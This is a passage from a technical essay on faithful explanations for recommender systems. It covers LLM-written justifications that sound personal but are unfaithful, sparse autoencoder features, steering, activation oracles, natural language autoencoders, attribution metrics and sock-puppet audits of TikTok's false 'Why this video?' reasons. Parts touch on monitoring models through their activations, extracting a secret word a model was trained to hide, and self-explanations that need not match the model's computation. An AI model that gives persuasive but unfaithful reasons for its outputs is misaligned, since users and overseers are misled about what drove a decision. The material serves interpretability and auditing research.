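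The template gave the true reason for the recommendation but got nearly the lowest possible mark for transparency. The prompted explanations got high marks for linking the track to the listener's tastes, which had played no part in the choice. The grader could not detect this because it was given the user's profile, the item and the explanation, but no description of how the recommender worked. Scores of this kind measure plausibility, even when the scale is labelled "transparency".

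Wording had a smaller effect once the model had the user's context. Compared with the context prompt, the critic's voice raised persuasiveness by about 0.3 points and lowered transparency by about 0.1. The reasoning prompt scored highest on accuracy, measured here as agreement with the user's known preferences. GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and graded these explanations, so the absolute scores may be too high.

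Oshchepkov and Tommasel conclude that designers could separate recommendation from explanation and let a language model justify even a simple or opaque recommender, but they also warn of "overpersuasion". The warning deserves more weight than the suggestion, because a service that took this approach could show users a personal reason for every item on a bestseller list, even though the list isn't personalized.

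### True facts that the user doesn't care about

A factually correct explanation can still conflict with the user's tastes. *Beyond Factual Correctness* describes a reader who liked *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* and gets a recommendation for *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*, a quiet novel about a lonely woman. G-Refer, a system that looks up facts in a graph before writing an explanation, recommended it for capturing the stress of modern office culture, which doesn't match this reader's tastes even though the book does.

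The paper measures the problem with two rates. The first is the share of features in an explanation that are not true of the item. The second is the share that the user's tastes do not support, meaning that the user never praised the feature and it is not close enough in meaning to the features they did praise. For books, G-Refer got 11% on the first rate and 46% on the second. Looking up facts had removed most of the errors about the books, but nearly half of the features still did not suit the reader.

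The paper's own system, PURE, chooses its evidence before writing any text. It searches a knowledge graph for paths from items in the user's history to the recommended item, and scores each path by how well it fits the user's interests and how specific it is. Generic links, such as a genre that thousands of books share, score low. A language model then writes the explanation from the five best paths. PURE's two rates for books were 10% and 17%, and it did better than the other systems on both rates for books, films and restaurants.

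The second rate is approximate because it compares each feature with the average of what the user has praised. If a user loves both slapstick and slow crime dramas, that average resembles neither. Still, when graduate students compared 450 pairs of explanations, the rate matched their preferences in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the dataset.

PURE selects paths that suit the user without checking whether they affected the ranking, so its explanations may be unfaithful. If the viewer likes T's director, PURE could choose the path through D even though D adds nothing to T's score. It is safer to test reasons for faithfulness first and then filter them by the user's preferences. If the true reason for a recommendation conflicts with the user's tastes, the recommendation may be poor, and the service should reconsider it instead of finding a more agreeable reason.

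### Writing no more than the attribution supports

These findings suggest a procedure, shown here for T:

1. **Verify the reason first.** B contributes most to T's lead. Rerun the recommender and its later rules without B. R then ranks above T, so the reason holds.
2. **List the permitted claims.** Here there are three: the viewer watched B; B was the largest influence on T's lead; without B, R would have ranked above T. Keep the signs, and leave out plot, genre and director unless the model used them and the attribution credits them.
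3. **Match the strength of the wording to the numbers.** B supplies 1.3 of the 2.25 points in T's favour, which justifies "mainly". If the largest contribution were 5% of the total, "partly" would already be generous, and "based on many films you have watched" would be more accurate.
4. **Use a template if one fits.** Use a language model only when the reasons vary too much for a manageable set of templates.
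5. **Give the language model only the permitted claims.** Leave out the user's profile and history, since that material made the popularity list look personal. Replace film titles with placeholders and restore them afterwards. Maes and colleagues note that language models tend to prefer what they already believe to the information in the prompt, and a famous title invites them to add what they know about the film.
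6. **Ask for a rewording and nothing else.** Do not ask for enthusiasm, a critic's voice or a link between a need and a feature. Allow the answer that there is no personal reason.
7. **Check the result statement by statement.** Split the text as Kabongo and Guigue did, but compare each statement with the list from step 2 instead of a review. Reject the text if even one statement lacks support. It need not cover every claim on the list. Have people check a sample, because the automatic checker makes mistakes too.
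8. **Have an honest fallback.** If the text fails twice, show the template. If the cause was popularity, write "Popular this week". If no reason passes step 1, show none.

Suppose the language model drafts "You loved the slow-burning tension of B, so T will have you gripped." The history shows that the viewer watched B, not that they loved it. The film model doesn't measure tension, and T's score doesn't predict that anyone will be gripped, so the service instead prints "We suggest T mainly because you watched B. Without it, we would have put R first."

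## Reading human concepts out of a model's internal numbers

The explanation "We suggest T mainly because you watched B" leaves out what mattered about B. The film model holds that information only as two unnamed numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a neural network's computation from its internal parts, has tools that can turn such numbers into named concepts, such as "slow dramas". Researchers developed most of these tools for language models and have recently begun to use them on recommenders.

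### Superposition

A model can store more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept a direction, meaning a particular combination of the numbers, instead of a number of its own. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose the film model stores three tastes in its two numbers:

- Crime films: (1, 0.5)
- Slow dramas: (0, 1)
- War films: (0, −1)

The second number goes up for crime films and slow dramas and down for war films, so it has no single meaning. Our viewer's embedding, (1.0, 1.2), equals 1.0 × crime films + 0.7 × slow dramas.

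This works as long as each person has only a few of the tastes. A viewer who liked slow dramas and war films equally would get (0, 0), the same as someone who liked neither. Real embeddings have many more numbers, which reduces the interference between unrelated concepts but doesn't eliminate it.

Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a paper from Amazon, give a reason to expect superposition in recommenders. They assume that each shopper mixes a few types of behaviour, called modes, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and that each purchase comes from one mode. If the system averages the embeddings of everything a shopper bought, the result is approximately

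u ≈ Σ w(k) × d(k)

Here w(k) is the share of the shopper's behaviour that comes from mode k, and d(k) is the average embedding of the products people buy in that mode. A shopper who is 70% dog lover and 30% new parent gets 0.7 times the dog-lover direction plus 0.3 times the new-parent direction. The derivation applies to embeddings that average over purchases. In a transformer, one purchase can change how the network treats another, so the formula is a hypothesis that needs testing there.

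### The sparse autoencoder

The owner of a trained model has the embeddings but not the list of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for them by rewriting each embedding as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns the embedding u into a list of feature strengths f. Its decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, to rebuild the embedding as û:

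f = ReLU(E × u + b)

û = D × f

Training adjusts E, b and D. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and ReLU replaces negative results with 0. In the film model, a working encoder could compute the strength of crime films as the embedding's first number, slow dramas as the second number minus half the first, and war films as the negative of the second number. For our viewer this gives 1.0, 0.7 and −1.2, and ReLU changes the −1.2 to 0. The decoder returns 1.0 × (1, 0.5) + 0.7 × (0, 1) = (1.0, 1.2), which is the original embedding.

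Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖û − u‖² + λ × Σ f

The squared difference penalises a bad reconstruction, and the sum penalises every active feature. Without the sum, all exact reconstructions of an embedding would have the same loss. For example, 1.0 × crime films + 1.0 × slow dramas + 0.3 × war films also gives (1.0, 1.2). Its strengths add up to 2.3, against 1.7 for the version with two tastes. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.23 and 0.17, so training favours the version with two tastes.

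Some autoencoders instead keep only the k strongest features and set the rest to zero. In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) trained 288 sparse autoencoders on recommenders and found this version easier to tune, because small changes in λ could ruin the other version.

The loss does not refer to meaning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that directions nobody could read would do just as well in training. Somebody has to look at each feature afterwards and decide what to call it.

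### Giving a feature a name

Language models now do most of the naming. Kozaczuk and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the histories of ten users who strongly activated a feature and ten other users chosen at random, and asked for the pattern that only the first group shared. The model returned a name (such as "Premium_Dog_Food_Buyers"), a one-sentence description and a confidence score. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, gave GPT-4.5 the films or artists that activated each feature most and let it assign a label if they had a common theme. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model that writes an explanation from the feature's direction alone, without examples.

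Many of the names fit well. Arviv and colleagues checked theirs against MovieLens genre labels. In their matrix factorization model, the 50 films that most activated the comedy feature were all comedies, and the horror feature was equally accurate. The crime and animation features were only 52% and 48% accurate, partly, they suggest, because some films lack the right genre label. Another feature responded to popularity, and the ten films that activated it most were on average among the most popular 4.35%. Such a feature could help explain recommendations honestly, since a film's popularity is often the true reason for recommending it.

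Other features are hard to name. Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with 50 features on product embeddings from Amazon's fashion shop. Features 0 to 21 got broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which describe the whole shop. A Matryoshka autoencoder must rebuild each embedding from its first few features alone, then from the first ten, and so on, which pushes early features towards general concepts. Some vagueness is therefore expected, but these 22 features are useless for explaining anything to a customer.

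Even a name that fits the examples can be wrong. The usual check is whether the name predicts when the feature will be active on new inputs. But if most slow dramas in the catalogue date from the 1970s, "slow dramas" and "films from the 1970s" would both predict our feature well, though the model may use only one of them. Šekrst and Geld note that the OpenAI researchers who first automated such labels, for neurons in GPT-2, acknowledged this limit, and that a label based on a correlation may fail when the data change.

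### Testing whether the concepts are really there

Nobody knows the true list of modes for real users, so Kozaczuk and colleagues first built a synthetic dataset in which the modes were known. They defined 75 modes and gave each of 100,000 synthetic shoppers between two and six of them. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the purchase histories, with 5% to 20% of orders unrelated to the shopper's modes. The researchers then computed embeddings, trained a sparse autoencoder with 300 features, and compared its directions with the true ones.

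The autoencoder found 73 of the 75 modes (97%) in embeddings from a transformer recommender trained on these histories. FastICA, an older method that looks for statistically independent components, found 59%, and K-means, which groups similar users, found 52%. A mode counted as found if at least one feature's direction had a cosine of 0.7 or more with it, where 1 means the same direction.

The autoencoder was better at finding the directions than at measuring how much of each mode a shopper had. It scored 0.58 out of 1 on the measurement, while the best possible linear reading of the embeddings scored 0.78. It also tended to split one mode across several features. On embeddings of 128 numbers, the typical correlation between a feature and its mode was about 0.35, and merging features with similar directions raised it to about 0.70. A service that prints "your strongest taste is X" needs the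 strengths to be right, so these weaker results matter more for explanations than the 73 modes do.

The synthetic shoppers also behave exactly as the theory assumes, which real shoppers may not. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore also used real data: 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 US consumers, and a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They tested the feature names by using them to search for users. Given a request such as "Fans of Stanley Kubrick films", a language model picked the features whose names seemed relevant, and the system ranked users by how strongly they activated those features. The table gives the lift, which is the number of matching users at the top of the ranking divided by the number expected in a random list of the same length.

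| Search task | Sparse autoencoder | FastICA | K-means | Text comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers by product category | 1.93 | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.39 |
| Shoppers by life event | 5.30 | 4.75 | 4.29 | 2.13 |
| Film viewers, SASRec recommender | 2.53 | not reported | 2.16 | 1.64 |
| Film viewers, BERT4Rec recommender | 2.38 | not reported | 2.41 | 1.64 |

The text comparison matches the request directly with a summary of what each user bought or watched. All three decompositions beat it by this measure, which is good evidence that the embeddings contain nameable concepts. The evidence that sparse autoencoders find them best is much weaker. The film results for the autoencoder and K-means do not differ significantly. When a different model, Llama 3.3, named the shopping features from one training run, the autoencoder's lead over FastICA on life events shrank from 0.32 to about 0.03.

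The life events, which people had reported in a survey, were having a baby and moving house. A company could therefore find likely new parents by typing a sentence, a risk that Kozaczuk and colleagues warn about. They add that an owner can remove a sensitive direction from the embedding only after naming it.

### Random directions and single neurons

An autoencoder can produce readable features without having learned the model's real directions. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Kozaczuk and colleagues, fixed an autoencoder's directions at random and trained only the rest of it. They tested this on language models, using activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at one point for a given input. When the autoencoder had far more features than the activation had numbers, the version with random directions could match a fully trained one.

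The two-number film model helps explain how that can happen. If someone draws 300 arrows at random on a sheet of paper, neighbouring arrows are 1.2 degrees apart on average, so one will lie close to any taste. A language model would give that arrow a sensible name, even though no one had learned anything about the recommender. With more dimensions, it takes many more arrows to get that close.

Kozaczuk and colleagues ran a variant of this test on their synthetic shoppers. The random version kept up only when embeddings were very short, with as few as 16 numbers for 300 features, and fell behind as they grew. They left it out of the tests on real data, where the autoencoders had four features per number in the embedding, because they reasoned that four was too few for it to do well. The synthetic results make that a reasonable inference, but the test takes little compute, and a team that wants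 to show feature names to users should run it on its own model.

Some researchers argue that single neurons, the basic units of a neural network, are mostly readable without an autoencoder. If so, a team whose recommender runs on a language model could examine the model's neurons directly.

The argument does not apply to the embeddings of a matrix factorization, because rotating them all together leaves every score unchanged. In the film model, a 90-degree rotation turns (x, y) into (−y, x). The viewer becomes (−1.2, 1.0) and T becomes (−2, 1), and T's score is still 2.4 + 1.0 = 3.4. R still scores 2.6. Training therefore does not favor either version, so any meaning in the first number would be an accident. In a neural network, a function such as ReLU is applied to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values would change the output. Single neurons may therefore be readable in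 the hidden layers of a neural recommender even if the numbers in its embeddings are not.

### From a name to a cause

Even if the features and their names are right, "because you like crime films" may be the wrong explanation. Crime films is the viewer's strongest feature, at 1.0, but a feature's contribution also depends on its direction. Multiplying each feature's strength by the dot product of its direction with T and with R gives its contribution.

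| Feature | Strength | To T's score | To R's score | To T's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime films | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Slow dramas | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.35 | +1.05 |
| War films | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 3.4 | 2.6 | +0.8 |

The crime feature supplies most of T's score, but it adds even more to R's. Without it, T would lead by 1.05 instead of 0.8. Without the slow-drama feature, R would win by 2.25 to 2.0, so that feature is the reason T came first. The service can also trace the slow-drama feature back to the user's history. B adds 0.9 to it and C adds 0.55, while A and D reduce it. B and C are also the two films whose deletion put R first, so the explanation "We suggest T because you watch slow dramas such as B" agrees with both tests.

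For a neural recommender, the equivalent check is to change the strength of a feature, rerun the model and see what happens to the ranking. Researchers call this steering, and the results so far are mixed.

Alfasi and colleagues picked six features that their language model had labelled as women's fashion, and multiplied their strengths by 1.5 or 0.5 for 50 users. Women's products made up 53% of the top 50 recommendations before the change, 54% after the increase and 52% after the reduction. The lists kept 97% of their items. The researchers present this as causal evidence for a controllable gender axis. The share moved in the expected direction, but a change of one percentage point suggests that these features have little influence on whether the system recommends women's products. The researchers trained the autoencoder on product embeddings but changed the features of users, which may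 partly explain the small effect. Scaling six random features for comparison would show whether the one-point change is specific to the women's fashion features.

Arviv and colleagues got a larger effect by raising one genre feature in Bob Dylan's embedding in a music recommender. Dylan then entered the top 30 for listeners of metal, contemporary pop or electronic music who had shown no interest in him. This proves that the feature can change a ranking, but not that it explains ordinary recommendations, because Dylan's real audience would never have produced the edited embedding. A company could also use the method to push an artist on people while the explanation shows them a genre they like.

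An autoencoder can rebuild an embedding almost perfectly and still change the recommendations, because small errors can matter a lot to a ranking. To address this, Arviv and colleagues added a second training penalty for differences between the scores the recommender computes from the original embeddings and from the rebuilt ones. The recommender's weights stay frozen while gradients pass through it to the autoencoder. Without this penalty, the top 30 recommendations from the rebuilt embeddings agreed poorly with the original top 30. When the penalty was too strong, more features became active at once and they became harder to interpret.

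Spišák and colleagues put the sparse autoencoder inside the recommender. The recommender's encoder turns a user's history into an embedding, the autoencoder reconstructs that embedding from its features, and the recommender's decoder scores the films from the result. Any feature the system reports is therefore part of its computation. With 32 active features, ELSA, a simple linear recommender, kept 97% of its original accuracy on films. Because ELSA's decoder is linear, a service could also calculate each feature's contribution to a score, as in the film table.

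They named the features by matching them with tags that MovieLens users had written. People's names worked best, and "Quentin Tarantino" was among the most distinctive tags in all three models they analysed. "Boring" was among the worst. To steer, they scaled the user's feature strengths to add up to 1 and mixed in the chosen feature:

new strengths = (1 − α) × user's strengths + α × chosen feature

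For one lover of classic Hollywood films, raising the "Love story" feature with α = 0.15 added *Titanic* to the recommendations, but also *The Sound of Music* and *Casablanca*, which suit that person's existing taste.

Steering failed with MultVAE, a neural recommender, even though its features seemed the easiest to name. By one of the researchers' two measures, they matched the tags more closely than the other models' features did, so an explanation based on names alone would have looked best for this model. But when the researchers looked for the feature that best represented each tag, many tags led to the same few features, and raising those did not bring up the right films. Choosing the feature most specific to each tag helped only partly.

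A language model experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) shows the same gap. When asked for the colour of grass, the model activated two features that seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature turned out to concern green in the number codes web designers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing that feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

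They then collected ten groups of similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the examples that activated each feature most. Adding the words each feature promotes and the later features it feeds into improved the score to 0.355. The experiment is small, and Anthropic presents it as preliminary. Still, Arviv's and Alfasi's groups named features in recommenders from such examples alone, and here those examples were barely better than guessing for identifying the feature that affected the answer.

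### Attribution graphs for language models

A recommender that runs on a language model has no short list of embeddings to decompose. It reads the history as text and produces an activation for every word, or piece of a word, at every layer. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to follow a computation through these layers. They work in three steps:

1. Train a substitute model that imitates the original but computes with sparse features that people can name.
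2. Run a prompt through it and draw a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the answer.
3. Change a feature in the original model and check that the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the standard example, described by Šekrst and Geld, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and activated a "Texas" feature before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The features belong to the substitute model, so the graph alone would explain only the substitute. The third step measures the effect on the original model's answer, so it would probably expose a wrong graph.

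The same method could help explain why T beat R. If a graph showed a "slow drama" feature feeding into the choice of T, an engineer could suppress that feature and see whether the model chose R instead.

Few services could spare the staff time to do this often. The graphs gave their developers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic reported that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. An average MovieLens history has 95 films, and their titles alone would run to a few hundred words. A team could justify that effort to investigate one serious complaint, but not to write a short explanation for every recommended film.

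The company also needs access to the model's internals. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs on popular models whose weights are public. A company that rents a closed model cannot use this software on it.

Much of the human effort goes into reading features. If 50 features are active at each of 500 word pieces, an engineer has 25,000 feature strengths to read for one text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 reports an attempt to reduce this number by averaging the activations over a whole message before applying a sparse autoencoder, which would leave 50. A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a message 77% of the time. But it picked the right message out of ten only 74% of the time from the averaged features, against 95% from the features for each word piece.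 For a recommender, the lost detail could include which film in the user's history mattered.

### Models that put activations into words

Another approach is to have a language model read the activations and describe them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. They add these activations to the oracle's own in an early layer, at marked positions in the prompt, and follow them with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no classifications, and guessing the words that came before or after an activation. Training the oracle for a small model took ten hours on one graphics processor.

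The oracles were then tested on models that had learned not to reveal a secret word. The oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. They can therefore extract information that is absent from the text, although they were usually wrong. Karvonen and colleagues list these errors as a main limitation. An oracle usually answers even when it has little evidence, and it does not show how it reached that answer.

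An oracle's answer can also be true of the viewer but unrelated to what the recommender computed. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and then answer from that text. If asked whether our viewer likes slow dramas, it might recover the titles of A, B, C and D and reason about them as any film fan would. The text generators in the previous section made the same error when they drew on reviews and user profiles.

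Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without needing a question about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents an autoencoder that uses a paragraph of English in place of a list of features. One copy of the language model turns an activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy closely rebuild the original activation. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

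The descriptions have helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. A team with a language-model recommender could look for faults in the same way.

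The descriptions usually get the general theme right, but they sometimes include false details about the input, such as a historical source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes, give more weight to statements that recur from one word's description to the next, and check important findings with other methods.

Šekrst and Geld object that even a perfect reconstruction would show only that a description identifies an activation, not that it explains what the activation does. In the film model, for example, the description "This viewer watched A, B, C and D" is enough to rebuild the embedding (1.0, 1.2) exactly, but it contains no reason for recommending T.

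Later findings support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that the versions released for open models mostly summarise the input and rely heavily on invented quotations from it. The paper also argues that some descriptions reflect the describing model's own processing rather than that of the model under study. This is a serious problem for recommenders, because a language model that knows films could supply a convincing reason for T from general knowledge.

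Editing the description partly checks whether it is right. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. The model switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" in roughly half the attempts. For film T, the service would change "slow dramas" to another taste and see whether R moved ahead. If it did, the activation would have some influence on the ranking, but "slow dramas" could still be the wrong name for what the edit changed.

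## Checking an explanation against the model's computation

The film service accepts "because you watched B" if T loses first place when the viewer deletes B. This check gives a yes or no for one explanation. A team that wants to compare explanation methods, or check whether a model update made its explanations worse, needs a number it can average over thousands of users. Researchers use several such measures, which can give conflicting results even for film T.

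### Four removal tests

Barkan and colleagues evaluate explanations with four tests. Each test uses the films that an explanation ranks highest to edit the user's history, then reruns the recommender.

- POS@K is 1 if the recommended item is still in the top K without the named films, and 0 if it has dropped out. The average over users is the share of recommendations that survive, so lower is better.
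- DEL is the item's score without the named films, divided by its original score. Lower is better.
- INS is the item's score from a history that contains only the named films, divided by its original score. Higher is better.
- CDCG is 1 / log₂(1 + rank), where rank is the item's place without the named films. It is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.33 for seventh, so lower is better.

The table applies them to explanations of T that name a single film. There are only two candidates, so K is 1.

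| Film named | POS@1 | DEL | INS | CDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| D | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1 |

B gets the best mark on every test, alone or tied, and D gets the worst. T loses first place when C is removed, so C gets the same mark as B on POS and CDCG. But T keeps 97% of its score, so on DEL C does almost as badly as D, which contributes nothing. A does better than C on DEL but worse on POS, which is the kind of conflict that Shanklin and colleagues proved possible.

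Which metric to use depends on the written purpose. DEL suits a viewer who wants fewer films like T, and POS or CDCG suits an engineer who wants to know why T ranked above R.

DEL also depends on how the model scales its scores. Suppose the film model passes each score s through 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), a common way to map scores to between 0 and 1. T's 3.4 becomes 0.968, and the 1.2 it gets without B becomes 0.769. The DEL for naming B rises from 0.35 to 0.79, although the ranking and the influence of B are the same. A DEL of 0.79 on one recommender therefore can't be compared with a DEL of 0.35 on another.

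The tests also differ in how many films they remove. One version removes a fixed number, such as two. Another removes films step by step in the explanation's order and averages the results. If the explanation orders the films by their contribution to T's score, the test removes B first, then A, then C. T loses first place when B is removed, regains it when A is also removed (0.1 against −0.15), and loses it again when C is removed, so the average POS@1 is 0.33. If the explanation instead orders the films by their contribution to T's lead, the test removes C before A, T never returns to first place, and the average is 0.

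### How the attribution methods compare

Barkan and colleagues tested ten methods on three recommenders by explaining each user's top recommendation. The table gives the step-by-step version of POS@5 on MovieLens for eight of the methods. A value of 0.189 means that, on average, the recommended film was still in the top five at 18.9% of the steps.

| Method | Matrix factorization | VAE | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|
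| SPINRec | 0.410 | 0.189 | 0.185 |
| Path integration from an empty history | 0.418 | 0.236 | 0.211 |
| FIA | 0.432 | 0.234 | 0.215 |
| LXR | 0.457 | 0.348 | 0.249 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.646 | 0.412 | 0.263 |
| ACCENT | 0.707 | 0.483 | 0.306 |
| LIME-RS | 0.644 | 0.502 | 0.291 |
| SHAP4Rec | 0.812 | 0.602 | 0.501 |

Cosine similarity takes little compute because it never runs the recommender. It ranks the films in the user's history by how closely their embeddings match the direction of the recommended film's embedding. On the VAE it scores 0.412, where lower is better. SPINRec scores 0.189, so running the model can help a lot, but SHAP4Rec also runs the model and scores 0.602. SHAP4Rec comes last on all three recommenders, probably because it cannot order the films inside a cluster.

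ACCENT's poor result may reflect the test more than the method. ACCENT looks for the smallest set of films whose removal would let one rival replace the recommended item, while the step-by-step test scores an ordering of the user's whole history. LXR's clear win over cosine similarity on matrix factorization also conflicts with the comparisons by Varasteh's group, but that group measured something different, namely how many films had to be removed before an item dropped in the ranking.

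A home screen can show only a few reasons, so the fixed-length results matter more to a service. When the two films that SPINRec ranks highest are removed, the recommended film stays in the VAE's top five in 90.3% of cases, compared with 97.6% for cosine similarity and 99.4% for SHAP4Rec. When four films are removed, SPINRec's figure falls to 68.7% on the VAE but is still 91.1% on matrix factorization.

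The film service needs only T to lose first place, so more of its explanations would pass. Removing SPINRec's best two items also had more effect on a set of music ratings from Yahoo, where the recommendation stayed in the VAE's top five in 74% of cases. Even so, the best method in the comparison usually cannot find two films that account for a recommendation, which fits the long sets that Varasteh's group found. Barkan and colleagues also excluded explanations that name one film, such as "Because you watched B", from their main results because the results for these explanations were unstable and hardly distinguished the methods.

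### Where the removal tests mislead

Removing films creates histories that no user has. To compute INS, for example, the recommender scores an item from a history of only two films. On the VAE, the recommended film scored 3.6 times as high with SPINRec's two-film histories as with the full history. The other films may have lowered the score, or the model may react strongly to such short histories because few appeared in its training data. INS can't distinguish these explanations, so a high value is weak evidence that the two films were the reason for the recommendation.

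This problem affects DEL and POS much less when they remove only a few films, because a long history minus two or three films still looks like any other. Viewers can also delete films themselves, so the edited history is the case that matters to the film service. The problem affects the step-by-step tests more, because their later steps remove almost the entire history.

SPINRec's lead has a different problem. SPINRec uses a fidelity metric to pick the best of about ten candidate explanations, and the researchers then compare it with other methods using the same kind of metric. Path integration without this selection scores 0.236 on the VAE, no better than FIA's 0.234, so SPINRec's whole lead over FIA comes from the selection and the sampled histories.

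If a service wants a set of films whose removal dislodges T, it is sensible to check ten sets and keep the one that works, and a service can do this for every user. But the comparison between methods is uneven, because a method that gets ten tries will tend to beat one that gets a single try. LIME-RS gives different answers on different runs, so it could also keep the best of ten. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of tries, and would select with one metric and grade with an unrelated one.

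Papers can mean different things by "fidelity", so it also helps to check the definition. In *Learning Post-Hoc Causal Explanations for Recommendation* (2020), "model fidelity" is the percentage of recommendations for which a method can produce any explanation. A program that gave "popular in your country" as the explanation for every item would therefore score 100%, whether or not popularity affected the recommendations.

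### Checking a platform from outside

All of these tests require rerunning the recommender, which an outsider checking a social network's explanations can't do with only an account. But a researcher who creates the account knows every action taken on it, and can look for explanations that cite actions that never happened.

*Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) tests the reasons TikTok lists under "Why this video?" in its share menu. The researchers set up sock-puppet accounts, collected the recommended videos and the reasons given for them, and compared the reasons with the accounts' behaviour. TikTok told an account that had never commented on anything "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its recommended videos. Some reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation.

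The comment reason is factually inconsistent, because the account made no comments. It is also almost certainly unfaithful, since a comment that doesn't exist cannot have raised a score. Outsiders can't tell whether TikTok drew the reason from a stock list or mistook some other signal for a comment. Social Media Today noted that TikTok introduces the list with the words "may include". That wording partly defends the company, but a reason that cannot apply is wrong even on a list of possible reasons.

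This kind of audit can show that a reason is false, but not that it is faithful to the model. If an account had commented on cooking videos and TikTok gave that as the reason for recommending another one, the reason would be true, but TikTok might have chosen the video based on watch time alone. A sock puppet also can't disprove "popular in your country". The 34% is therefore a minimum for the share of that account's videos with a false reason, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining reasons were faithful.

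TikTok has changed since then. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier sock-puppet studies of what personalises the feed, all of which predate the EU's Digital Services Act. The replication took about nine person-months of work over five months. Each test account watched 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart, alongside a control account. An audit more than three years earlier had found that following an account influenced the feed most, but the replication found that watch time did.

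When the researchers repeated some of their own scenarios within a short period, the results hardly changed, so the method seems stable. The findings go out of date because TikTok's algorithm, content and website keep changing. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, from KInIT, the team's own institute, gives the example of a bot that accepts cookies by looking for a button marked "Allow All". The bot stops working when TikTok renames the button "Accept". Findings also depend on the auditors' choices. Mosnar and colleagues got completely different findings from the same data by changing the evaluation metric.

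They borrowed metrics from the explanation audit but did not repeat its check of the reasons, so the 34% is still a finding about TikTok before the Act. Their work also suggests a weakness in audits of this type. They used GDPR requests to get the data TikTok held on their bots, and found that the recommender may have ignored some of the bots' likes and follows.

Any auditor can make such a request. The request matters because an auditor's log of a bot's behaviour may differ from the record the recommender used. If TikTok discarded a bot's likes, "You liked similar videos" would be true of the bot but unfaithful to the model. This problem does not affect the comment finding, because discarding data cannot create comments.

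Auditors now have better tools. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, moved from TikTok's website to its mobile app, which accounts for about two thirds of TikTok's traffic, and found a way to clone an account. They replay one account's viewing history to TikTok's servers from fresh accounts, which TikTok then treats like the original. They can then make one copy behave differently and attribute any difference in the feed to that change.

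The researchers used the clones to study users' control over their feeds. Some clones skipped every video on a topic such as cooking, while others marked such videos "Not Interested". Both methods made the topic appear less often, and the button usually worked better, although users can reach it only through the share menu or a long press. When clones went back to watching the topic, many of their feeds filled up with it again.

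The same technique could test explanations. If TikTok gave a liked video as its reason for a recommendation, an auditor could build one clone with that like and one without it, and see whether the recommendation still appeared without the like. A single video would be too noisy a signal, so the auditor would need to compare how often similar videos appeared across many clones. Kaplan and colleagues also note that TikTok may treat a tap on "Share" as interest in the video. The explanations are in the Share menu, so reading one could change the feed.

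The method is now well established. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 sock-puppet experiments across three US states for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

### Planting a hint

A service whose recommender runs on a language model can ask the model why it chose T. The answer is a self-explanation, a reason that a language model gives in words for its own output. It costs almost nothing, but nothing forces it to match the computation. Researchers usually test such reasons with questions that have a right answer:

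1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
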